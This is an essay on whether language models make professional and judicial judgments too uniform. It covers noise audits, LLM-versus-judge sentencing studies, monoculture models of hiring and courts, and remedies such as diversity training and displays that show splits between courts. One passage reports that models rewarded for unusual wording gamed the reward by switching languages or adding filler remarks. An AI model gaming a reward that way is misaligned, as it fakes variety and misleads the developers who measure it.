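If two farmers with the same seed and the same delay get opposite rulings because different judges heard their cases, the loser has a fair grievance even if both rulings are defensible.

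Uniform readings also save money, because people who can predict a court's decision have less reason to go to court. Suppose a farmer claims $20,000 for a ruined crop, and a trial would cost each side $2,000. The farmer thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so a trial is worth $12,000 to him after costs. The seed company puts his chance at 40 per cent and expects a trial to cost it $10,000. It won't offer the $12,000 he would need to settle, so they go to court. If a uniform reading led both sides to put his chance at 55 per cent, a trial would be worth $9,000 to the farmer and cost the company $13,000, so both would be better off settling for any amount in between.

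The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, made a broader case against disagreement among experts in the 2021 book *Noise*. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same, and measure it with a noise audit, in which professionals judge the same cases separately. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) reports their audit of an insurance company. The premiums that underwriters set for the same policy differed by a median of 55 per cent, which is the difference between quotes of $725 and $1,275. Claims adjusters' payouts for the same claim differed by 43 per cent. When the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10 per cent.

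Judges vary a great deal too. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study in which the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. TRAC, a research centre that publishes US immigration court records, found that judges in the San Francisco immigration court granted asylum in between 4.8 and 97.1 per cent of their cases over six years. TRAC cautions that judges in different cities may differ because they hear different kinds of claims, but that explanation is less convincing for judges in the same city.

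Rules can reduce this variation. After the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 led to mandatory guidelines for US federal judges, sentences varied much less. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and strategy+business reports that the disparity then doubled. According to the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants convicted of the same crime also widened, so giving judges more freedom seems to have increased bias as well as noise.

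Bias is a consistent error in one direction, and noise is scatter, measured here as a standard deviation. The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Suppose judges' sentences are on average one year too long, with a standard deviation of three years. Their average squared error is 1 + 9 = 10. A model whose sentences are on average two years too long, with a standard deviation of one year, is more biased but has a lower error, 4 + 1 = 5. If its sentences were on average four years too long, with the same standard deviation, its error would be 16 + 1 = 17, which is higher than the judges' error.

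Greater uniformity can therefore come with better or worse judgment. TRAC (2026) reports that immigration judges denied 94 per cent of asylum claims in June 2026. Judges who deny nearly every claim can't differ much in their decisions, but that doesn't make them better at recognising who is in danger.

### Models and 123 retired judges

*Noise* is mostly about human judgment, but researchers have since compared judges with language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) gave two fictional cases involving rape and violence to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers tried prompting the models with no examples, with a few examples, and with instructions to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers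 suggest that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence. They argue that if models outperform judges even on this minimal standard, the models must be closer to any plausible truth. Their argument holds for a model that gives exactly the average sentence, because such a model is never further from the truth than the judges typically are, but it can fail for other models.

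Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 10 years differs from it by only 2, so it does better than the judges on the study's measure. If the right sentence is 12 years, the model is also more accurate, because it is off by 2 years and the judges are off by 4 on average. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the model is off by 6 years and the judges are still off by 4 on average.

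The benchmark also hides any error that the judges share. If all of them treat violence too leniently, a model that copies their leniency will look accurate. Two cases also can't show whether a model adjusts properly to the facts. A model that gave every violent offender the same typical sentence would be very consistent and could do well on two typical cases.

Other experiments support the finding on consistency more than the one on accuracy. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a 2026 pilot study of sentencing, found consistent results across repeated runs of one model and between different models, so choosing different suppliers might not restore much variety among courts. Sun, Zappala and colleagues, in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, found that models acting as jurors were more consistent than people but still biased.

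Models may also be consistent because they ignore considerations that people weigh. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced legal rules against fairness in the particular case. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and ignored the rules when told to do justice. Asking them to predict what a judge would do made them only somewhat less rigid.

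Whether that rigidity is a fault depends on what judges are for. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner described an experiment in which human judges and language models decided which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and correctly. Posner thinks this may still be a weakness, because law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges. Posner and Saran, quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome, and that their differing judicial philosophies are also a strength. Only the second argument supports variety, since judges could all be flexible and still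 make the same exceptions.

### Nine judges and one model

The classic argument for independent judgment is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

If nine judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. This is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of the chance that exactly k judges are right, which is C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9 − k). A language model that is right 80 per cent of the time is more accurate than any one of these judges but less accurate than their majority.

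| How the nine judges decide | Each judge right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 90% |
| Each copies the model half the time | 75% | 83% |
| All copy the model | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, each judge decides separately whether to copy the model. When the model is right, each judge has an 85 per cent chance of being right, and the majority is almost certain to be right. When the model is wrong, each judge has only a 35 per cent chance of being right, and the majority has a 17 per cent chance. Since the model is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 83 per cent of the time overall. Using the model therefore makes each judge more accurate but the court as a whole less accurate.

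A model that was right 95 per cent of the time would beat the independent majority. Copying is harmful in this example only because the model's accuracy falls between 70 and 90 per cent.

The judges' own independence is also doubtful. Suppose one question in five is misleading, and each judge has a 30 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly and an 80 per cent chance on the rest. Each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 80 per cent of the time, no more often than the model. If eight of the judges follow whoever decides first, the court is right 70 per cent of the time and would do better to follow the model.

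Most judges also don't vote in groups of nine, and a trial judge decides alone. If nobody combines or compares the separate judgments, copying the model is better, because 80 per cent of litigants get the right result instead of 70. Independence has value when an appeal panel votes, when a higher court compares lower courts' decisions, or when guideline writers weigh the views of many doctors.

### When a better tool gives worse results

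Competition can produce a loss similar to the one in the jury example, even when nobody adds up votes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each want one candidate from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human adviser's ranking or a more accurate algorithm, which gives every user the same ranking.

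Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A human adviser ranks the outstanding candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 25 per cent and last 15 per cent. For the algorithm the figures are 65, 22 and 13 per cent. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two, so they miss the outstanding candidate the 13 per cent of the time that it ranks her last. If both use human advisers, they miss her only 11 per cent of the time, because the first firm has to hire an ordinary candidate (40 per cent) and the second firm's adviser then has to prefer the other ordinary candidate to her (27.5 per cent).

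Each firm nevertheless does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses human adviser | Rival uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses human adviser | 44.5% | 42.7% |
| Firm uses algorithm | 47.7% | 43.5% |

Both firms therefore choose the algorithm, and each ends up with a 43.5 per cent chance when it could have had 44.5 per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer because each driver sensibly takes it.

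They prove that for human advisers of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings have different first choices, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors, but not all. In one well-known model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

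The calculated losses are small. In one example with three candidates, the firms lose about 4 per cent by using the algorithm. In another example, with three firms, each firm gets a value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it.

Uniform readings can do more harm in larger markets. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model many firms that each make offers to applicants whose estimated value is above a cutoff. Under monoculture every firm uses the same estimate, while under polyculture each makes its own, with independent errors. An applicant needs only one firm's estimate to pass the cutoff, so under polyculture getting a job depends on the applicant's highest estimate. With many firms and no extreme errors, better applicants almost always have higher top estimates, so firms hire almost exactly the best applicants, even if no single firm is accurate and firms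 don't share what they know.

Monoculture can be worse at choosing people and still be better for most of those it chooses, because applicants get their first choice more often. If one firm wants them, all firms do, so everyone who gets a job gets the one they most wanted. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one under either system. Sending out more applications also helps less under monoculture, which is fairer to people who can't afford to apply widely.

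### A defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan helped start that criticism as a co-author of the 2021 paper.

They first consider the worry that one algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten are left without one whether employers share an algorithm or use different ones. Monoculture may change who those ten are, but it need not concentrate them in one social group. Discrimination may even be easier to find and correct when one ranking produces every outcome.

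The worry that people will game a single algorithm has some merit, because a lawyer who knows that every court uses the same model can write briefs to suit it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an algorithm combining several measures would be harder to game, and that even in a polyculture, where firms use different algorithms, people can pick one firm and game its test.

They find the arguments about information stronger, but give reasons to doubt that polyculture will do much better. The models behind those arguments assume independent errors, while real people share biases. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Separate algorithms also share errors when they learn from overlapping data, as language models do.

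Firms can also choose whether to adopt a shared tool, which limits the damage. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, study a general version of the hiring model. They prove that the candidates hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement, provided no firm can gain by switching advisers.

The proof compares the two sets of hires. If rivals have already hired candidates worth at least half of the best total, the limit holds immediately. Otherwise, candidates worth more than half of that total are still available to the firms that would hire them in the best arrangement. Each of these firms could pursue its candidates by switching to the adviser it would use in that arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much value.

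Losing half would still be a disaster, so the limit is reassuring mainly because the calculated losses are much smaller. The limit also requires each adviser to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that there is no limit if advice can violate this condition without restriction. The condition might fail in cases like the licence that all six models misread in Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiment, where the usual term misled every model in the same direction. The proof also assumes that firms choose freely, so it wouldn't cover a court service that required all its judges to use one tool.

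Hedden and Raghavan's third reason is that a single algorithm, which they call an ensemble, could combine all the information that separate ones would have used. In their simulations, firms chose from 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, and the error in each estimate had a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms shared one estimate per candidate under ordinary monoculture, used their own separate estimates under polyculture, and shared the average of those separate estimates under the ensemble. They hired the best candidates with the ensemble, slightly worse ones under polyculture, and somewhat worse ones still under ordinary monoculture.

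The ensemble does better because every decision uses all the information, but averaging helps much less when the estimates share errors. If nine estimates have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average's error has a standard deviation of 0.5/√9, or about 0.17. If each pair of errors has a correlation of one half, it is about 0.37, and adding more estimates can't bring it below 0.35. Combining several companies' language models may therefore add little on questions where they make the same mistakes. The majority vote of 15 models did worse on Colombian law than the best single model.

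Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that an ensemble is practical. To copy the judgment of many hiring managers, a developer would have to ask each manager about each candidate, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. An ensemble of judges' opinions would likewise require judges who had formed their own opinions.

### Settling too early

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that monoculture leads to too little exploration. Suppose two treatments are available, and the better one happens not to work for the first few patients. Doctors who want the best for each patient will choose the other treatment, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

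Hedden and Raghavan compare monoculture and polyculture in a model where people choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks whichever option has the better record so far. Under monoculture everyone sees one shared record, while under polyculture people belong to separate groups that see only their own. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to leave society wrong about which option is better. If a bad start had a 20 per cent chance of making a group abandon the better option for good, a society with one shared record would abandon it 20 per cent of the time. Four groups with independent starts would all abandon it only about 0.2 per cent of the time, and if any group kept it, that group's evidence could persuade the others.

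The philosopher Kevin Zollman had earlier used similar models to study science. In his simulations, scientists who saw all of one another's results agreed sooner than those who saw only a few colleagues' results, but they more often agreed on the worse theory. Stubborn scientists who kept working on an unpopular theory could also protect the group from premature consensus. In both cases, disagreement helped because it lasted long enough for evidence to accumulate before the group agreed. However, a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected could take far too long to agree.

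Sunstein gives a more everyday example of the same problem in his Big Brains interview. If the first two people at a meeting enthusiastically support opening an office in Singapore, the third may keep her doubts to herself, and the fourth then sees three people who seem to be in favour. Had the doubters spoken first, the same group might have rejected the idea. He also describes a music website experiment in which listeners in separate groups could see which songs were popular in their own group. The best songs never failed completely and the worst never reached the top, but almost anything could happen to the rest, much as luck helped decide which answers survived in Druck and Smith's simulations.

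Uniformity may cause less trouble in practice. Hedden and Raghavan point out that large online platforms deliberately try options that don't look best, and that a little randomness or variety among users can be enough to keep a system learning. A few doctors who ignore the usual recommendation, or a few judges who never consult a model, may therefore help everyone else a lot. But they have to produce evidence that others can see. Others can see whether a patient recovers after an unusual treatment, but an unusual judgment may not show whether the judge's reading was right.

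### From hiring to interpretation

Corbo applies the 2021 hiring result to courts and warns that a shared algorithm could create dangerous precedents. The warning may be right, but the hiring result doesn't establish it. The two firms lose because they can't both hire the same person, so the second to choose has to take the next name on a shared list. Courts don't compete for readings, so if a model identifies the better reading of "reasonable time", every court can adopt it.

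This difference also weakens part of the defence. Firms competing for candidates have to explore somewhat, because those that can't get their first choice must try someone else. In simulations of repeated hiring by Hedden and Raghavan, this competition made firms try many candidates, though polyculture still did better than ordinary monoculture. Courts face no similar pressure to try the second reading. Hedden and Raghavan's proof about exploration applies to options that everyone can choose at once, and they say it gives a strong reason to favour polyculture in such settings.

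The reply about exclusion also depends on a fixed number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan contrast this with film awards. Every awards show can choose the same actor, so if they all used one ranking, fewer actors would win anything. Legal claims are closer to film awards, because courts don't have to let a certain number of farmers win. If every court thinks six weeks is too late, every farmer who waited six weeks loses. The defence therefore doesn't carry over to law unchanged, and Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

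A deeper problem is that all these models assume a right answer. Some contested questions, such as whether a blood thinner would lengthen the lives of most 85-year-olds with a past stomach bleed, have a right answer that nobody can yet establish. Independent judgments can help there because their errors may cancel out. Where the law leaves two readings equally open, there are no errors to cancel, so the jury theorem doesn't apply. Counting votes may still be a fair way to choose, but the majority won't be more accurate.

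Close cases can be an argument for uniformity. If thirty days and sixty days are equally good limits for complaints about seed, farmers and sellers benefit when the same limit applies everywhere. It still matters who chooses the limit, because a legislature, unlike a model, has to answer to farmers and seed companies. Posner told an audience that in a close case he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

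Variety among professionals is also not always a good way to respect people's different values. One 85-year-old may most fear a stroke and another a second bleed, so perhaps they should get different treatment. But if their treatment differs only because they saw different doctors, either may get the one they didn't want. A single model that asked each patient what mattered most could serve them better than two doctors with fixed and opposite habits.

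The jury theorem assumes that people vote independently, but courts decide in sequence and are often supposed to follow precedent. Once an appeal court has ruled, the lower courts' agreement adds no evidence that the ruling was right. Independence therefore matters most before the appeal court rules, when a model's suggestion could influence several undecided courts.

### What a higher court learns from disagreement

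The US Supreme Court often takes a case because federal appeals courts have disagreed about the law. By then, appeals courts have explained their reasons for each reading, and lower courts have applied both to real disputes. The Supreme Court can see which reading led to confusion or indefensible results.

American contract law still allows this kind of comparison. California courts are more open to evidence from outside the contract, while New York courts keep closer to its wording. A court in another state choosing between these approaches can look at how often parties in California dispute contracts that seemed clear, and how often New York courts hold people to terms that neither side intended. If every state had taken the same approach, the court would have to guess how the alternative would work in practice.

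Suppose three regional courts consider the same new question, and each is independently right 70 per cent of the time. At least one of them will adopt the better reading 97 per cent of the time, and they will disagree 63 per cent of the time, which alerts a higher court to the problem. If all three follow a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, they will never disagree. The better reading will then be in use in only 80 per cent of cases, and in the other 20 per cent no disagreement will alert the higher court to the error.

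The losing party can still argue for the other reading on appeal, but an advocate can't show how a rule has worked over several years if no court has used it. But disagreement is useful only if someone eventually compares the results. If the higher court never takes the case, farmers on either side of a boundary live under different rules for decades, and nobody learns anything from the difference.

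### Conditions for wanting uniformity

Variety has little value on a settled question, such as a filing deadline or a standard antibiotic dose. A model that helps everyone get the answer right prevents mistakes without hiding any alternatives. Errors are also fairly easy to find, because people can check the statute or the dosing table.

The value of uniformity on a contested question depends heavily on how long a wrong reading would last. Suppose courts decide 1,000 cases a year on the same point. Independent judges, each right 70 per cent of the time, get about 300 wrong every year, but their disagreement leads a higher court to settle the point correctly after two years, by which time they have made about 600 wrong decisions. If all the judges instead follow a model that has an 80 per cent chance of having the right reading, they get either every case right or every case wrong, and the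 expected number of wrong decisions is 200 a year. Uniformity is then better only if a higher court would correct a shared mistake within three years.

A reading that courts can easily revise is a good candidate for uniformity, especially where people mainly need to know what the rule is. A small claims court that follows a common reading for a year while the legislature considers a new limit takes a modest risk. An appeal court that binds hundreds of judges, and may not return to the point for twenty years, has much more reason to form its own view before consulting a model. Some decisions can't be reversed for the person concerned even if the rule later changes, because by then a refused asylum seeker may have been returned to the country they fled, or a patient may have had a preventable stroke.

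It also matters whether anyone knows how the model tends to go wrong. If lawyers know that models favour the usual contract term, a judge can give less weight to a model's answer when the contract looks unusual, and the developer can try to correct the tendency. If nobody knows about an error, nobody has a reason to do either. The people most likely to find it are those who worked out the question without the model.

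## Measures that preserve disagreement

Developers can train models to give more varied answers, and toolmakers can display the readings that a single answer leaves out. Professionals can form their own view before consulting a model, and courts can protect the practices that reveal contrary readings. These measures act at different steps between people consulting the same model and adopting the same reading, so one may help where another fails.

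### Training for variety

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model receives higher rewards for better answers, so it tends to settle on whichever kind of answer scores best. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that also rewards answers for being different. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt, and a separate program sorts them by meaning. The method then multiplies each answer's quality score by its diversity score, which is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

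Suppose a model answers the question about the farmer's complaint four times. Three of the answers are "too late", each with a quality score of 0.8, and one is "timely", with a score of 0.7. Each "too late" answer differs from only one of the other three, so its reward is 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27. The "timely" answer differs from all three, so its reward is the full 0.7, and training makes it more likely. An incoherent answer with a quality score of 0.1 could never get a reward above 0.1, however unusual it was.

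In tests on a small Llama model, ordinary reinforcement learning cut the average number of distinct answers per prompt from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING left it at 5.49. DARLING also had a higher win rate on a standard test of quality, at 55.2 per cent against 48.7. A larger model, prompted to suggest one shop for a leather wallet, gave "Amazon" all four times before training with DARLING and three different shops afterwards. The only sign of a drawback was a slightly lower score than ordinary training on a set of hard prompts, though the margins of error overlap.

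Li and colleagues also tried rewarding unusual wording instead of unusual meaning. On maths problems, the model often earned that reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty. A developer who measured only wording could therefore report wide variety even if every answer gave the same interpretation.

The tests covered general requests, creative writing and maths, not contested professional questions. Even if DARLING worked equally well on those, the mix of readings it produced would not necessarily match the mix in the law. When two readings have the same quality score, the rarer one always gets a higher reward, which pushes the model towards an even split. Training also penalises large departures from the original model, which limits the shift. But the reward does not depend on how courts divide, so it would push in the same direction whether one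 court in twenty accepts a reading or nearly half do.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study the related problem of how to train several programs on one dataset so that each is accurate and they rarely all fail on the same person. Some shared errors come from random choices made during training, and retraining on the same data with new random choices can help with those. They prove that for learning methods with a certain kind of stability, the chance that every program fails on a case shrinks exponentially as the number of programs grows, provided a single program would usually get that case right.

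Other errors come from gaps in the data, and retraining can't fix them. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose members have good credit but unusual records. A dataset of 1,000 applicants has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from that group (0.999^1000), in which case every program trained on it may reject the group's members. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 applicants.

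These results are about yes-or-no classifications with a right answer, so they don't apply directly to readings of a statute. But training five models instead of one probably won't recover a reading that is missing from the data here either, so someone has to add the missing decisions.

### Asking for several answers

Lawyers and doctors can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change their prompts. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for several answers and a probability for each. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to produce the most typical joke every time. When it is asked for five jokes with a probability for each, the most typical response is a varied set.

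In tests with poems, stories and jokes, the technique produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, and quality fell when the researchers asked for too many answers at once. Users can also get rarer answers by requesting only those with a probability below, for example, 10 per cent.

The probabilities may add little. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain request for several jokes, and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. The gap was larger for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. A lawyer who asks for every reading of a clause may therefore get most of the benefit without asking for probabilities.

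In law the numbers could do harm, because a judge who sees "too late, 0.7" and "timely, 0.3" may assume that courts divide 70 to 30. At best, the figures reflect how often each reading appears in the model's training text, where one decision that two hundred commentators attacked may count for more than ten that nobody discussed. The frequencies of the model's answers over many runs and the probabilities it calculates for each option do not count decisions either, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that neither is interchangeable with the percentages the model states.

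### Covering every reasonable view

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for efforts to make models represent human disagreement instead of averaging it away. Wu and Bodhwani, who reviewed 70 works in and around this field, distinguish several aims. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views in one answer. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable. Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a perspective the user specifies. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a given population would give it.

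These aims would serve a judge differently. A model with Overton pluralism would set out both readings of "reasonable time", and a steerable one would argue the farmer's side on request. If judges divide 60 to 40 in favour of finding the complaint timely, a distributional model would tell 60% of the judges who asked that it was timely and the rest that it was late. That would preserve the division across the profession, but each judge would see only one reading, chosen by chance.

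In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the range of views current models present. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions on politics and values. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. They found six distinct views on gun control, so an answer that covered two of them would score 0.33, even if two thirds of participants held those two views.

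The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. A model that covered exactly one view on every question would have scored 0.17. The researchers also compared the results for seven of the models with those of an earlier study of political slant, and found that the models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer views. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is plausible because an answer can seem neutral by taking a bland middle position that omits minority views. A judge therefore can't tell from an even-handed tone whether an answer includes all the serious readings.

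Developers can train models to cover more perspectives. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model for matching a list of reference perspectives and for not repeating itself. On a test of how well answers matched the references, one small model scored 27.2 before training, when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7 without being asked to give several.

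The researchers' reference perspectives have a weakness that would matter in law. A machine wrote the original perspectives and people reviewed them, but the researchers also used a language model to add more until every situation had at least five. Many legal questions have only one or two defensible answers, so a model that has learned to produce five may make up the rest.

### Invented and falsely balanced readings

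Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity alongside coverage. Coverage is the share of real views that an answer includes, and validity is the share of views in the answer that are real. For example, courts may have adopted three readings of a clause. If a tool lists five readings, and courts have adopted only two of them, its coverage is two thirds and its validity is two fifths. Adding readings to the list can raise coverage but never lower it, so a developer who measured only coverage would have a reason to pad the list.

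A novel reading can be valuable if a lawyer presents it as novel, but it does harm when a tool presents it as one side of an existing split, because a judge may adopt it believing that other courts have tested it. Links to real cases reduce this risk, but someone still has to read the cases, since a tool can cite a real decision for a reading that the decision doesn't support.

False balance is harder to notice because every reading on the list is real. If nineteen courts have rejected a reading and one has accepted it, giving each side a paragraph of equal length makes the question look open. Listing one reading as two entries also distorts the balance. If a tool lists "too late because seed is perishable" separately from "too late because the planting season was over", an even split between late and timely looks like two against one.

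Attempts to report proportions can also err in the opposite direction, by leaving out a minority answer. Wu and Bodhwani describe a group that divides 70, 20 and 10 per cent among three answers, and a system that predicts 70, 30 and 0. The prediction misplaces only a tenth of the total, so it would score well on most measures of accuracy, but it omits an answer that one person in ten gave.

To report a split among courts faithfully, a tool has to start from the decisions rather than a model's opinions about them. It would search separately for decisions on each side, link each reading to the passages that adopt it, and show how many courts adopted it, their rank, and the dates of their decisions. Dates matter because recent decisions may have followed a model's answer, and counting them as independent support would further entrench a common reading. The results would still leave out disputes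 that the parties settled.

### One clause through two tools

The insurance dispute over the sunken trampoline shows how much the display of answers can matter. In March 2025, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, asked two models Judge Newsom's question, whether installing the trampoline was landscaping, ten times each. They used ChainForge, an open-source program that sends one or more versions of a prompt to different models and displays and saves all the answers. Eight of GPT-4's answers called the installation landscaping and the other two leaned that way, while all ten from Google's Gemini 1.5 leaned against it.

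A judge whose tool gives one answer would see no sign of this disagreement. If the tool ran on GPT-4, the judge would read that the work was landscaping, and asking again would produce much the same reply. If it ran on Gemini, both replies would be the opposite. Suppose 100 judges would divide 60 to 40 in favour of the contractor without the tool, and half of them follow it. The division becomes 80 to 20 with GPT-4 and 30 to 70 with Gemini, so the majority reading would depend on which supplier the court service had chosen.

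A tool that reports the split might instead show the table below. Nielsen and colleagues collected the model answers, but the decisions are invented.

| Reading | Decisions | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Landscaping, because the work reshaped the garden | Two trial courts, neither binding | GPT-4, 10 of 10 |
| Not landscaping, because the work installed play equipment | One appeal court in another state | Gemini 1.5, 10 of 10 |

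The judge still has to choose, but now has to give a reason for preferring one line of decisions to the other. The last column is a warning to the judge not to treat either model's answer as the ordinary meaning of the word, and adds nothing to the legal argument. If the display doesn't sway judges toward either line, their decisions stay split near 60 to 40.

An answer that presents competing readings takes longer to read than a one-sentence answer, and a judge who decides more than a hundred cases a month may not have the time. A toolmaker could reduce the reading time by showing competing readings only when a search finds decisions on both sides. That would leave out readings that no court has yet adopted, so it suits a trial judge better than an appeal court.

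Nielsen and colleagues also built a display for comparing many answers. One view highlights similar sentences in the same colour, and another fades repeated words so that the differences stand out. They applied it to thirty answers on "physically restrained" and found the same common core that Newsom had found by reading. But they warn that consistent answers can be wrong, and cite research in which consistent wrong answers led people to doubt their own correct beliefs. Displaying agreement could therefore make anchoring worse. They also suspect judges will consult models mainly on the hardest questions, much as child protection workers in one study relied more on an algorithm when they were unsure.

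### Consulting several models

Asking a second model would have exposed the disagreement about the trampoline, but on many questions it would reveal less. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues pooled the most representative answers from all eight models, the score rose only to 0.69, so nearly a third of the views were still missing. Kim and colleagues found a similar result when they pooled five models' arguments.

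Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong only about 1.5 per cent of the time. If half of each model's errors instead come from questions that mislead all three, and the rest are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about 14 per cent of the time. Disagreement is still a useful warning, so a professional who consults several models should pay more attention when they differ than when they agree.

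Asking several models takes time and lets people keep asking until one gives the answer they want. A lawyer preparing a brief may reasonably do that, but a judge should not.

### Deciding before asking

The easiest safeguard is to write down an interpretation, with reasons, before opening the tool, so that any later change is visible. Some of the German trainee doctors already did roughly this.

The user should not show the note to the model. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. A judge who types "I think six weeks was too late, am I right?" may therefore see fewer reasons to think otherwise than one who asks what courts have decided. Waldon and colleagues suggest asking for the strongest arguments on both sides. Nielsen and colleagues worry that asking this in an ordinary chat window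 still leaves the user open to anchoring and to unstable answers.

Deciding a case before using a language model protects a judge's conclusion from the model's influence better than it protects the reasoning. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges reached a decision and then had a language model write the justification. Those judges could disagree about outcomes while their reasons became similar. They could also miss mistakes in the reasons, because the text always supported what they had already decided. To avoid this, a judge has to write at least the main reason without help, which takes up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

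Training can encourage better habits. In Pakistan, the course on JudgeGPT shifted judges' requests away from general legal questions and towards editing and summarising. But a course that gives every judge the same recommended prompts removes some of the variation in wording that would otherwise produce different answers. Trainers could instead teach judges to put a question in two opposing forms and compare the replies.

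### Disclosure and court rules

When a judge discloses how they used a model, other people can repeat the query and contest it. Arbel and Hoffman want judges who ask a model about the ordinary meaning of a word to state the tool, the question and the weight they gave the answer. A judge who runs the parties' own contract through a model has in effect obtained an expert report that nobody can cross-examine. Arbel and Hoffman want that judge to go further and tell the parties in advance which model, version, prompt and settings they plan to use, or leave the task to a neutral expert.

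In *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 case in Washington, D.C., judges in the majority and the dissent cited competing ChatGPT queries on whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. Both sides published their queries, so readers could see that ChatGPT's answers had not settled the question.

Rules requiring disclosure may achieve little if people ignore them. Several US judges have required lawyers to disclose AI use or to have a person check AI-generated text. Nielsen and colleagues looked at 20 recent filings before California judges with such requirements and found no disclosures. The sample is small, and lawyers who hadn't used AI had nothing to disclose, but the researchers suspect that some who had used it kept quiet for fear of seeming careless.

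Neither disclosure rules nor Canada's rules against delegating decisions to AI would be enough to prevent uniform readings, because judges can obey both and still start from similar summaries. A rule to prevent uniformity would have to govern the content of those summaries, for instance by requiring them to list contrary decisions. The Slaw column quotes a senior English judge who warns of a drift towards "standardised prompts, standardised summaries, standardised risk scores and eventually standardised dispositions". The warning describes the problem well but imposes no duty on anyone.

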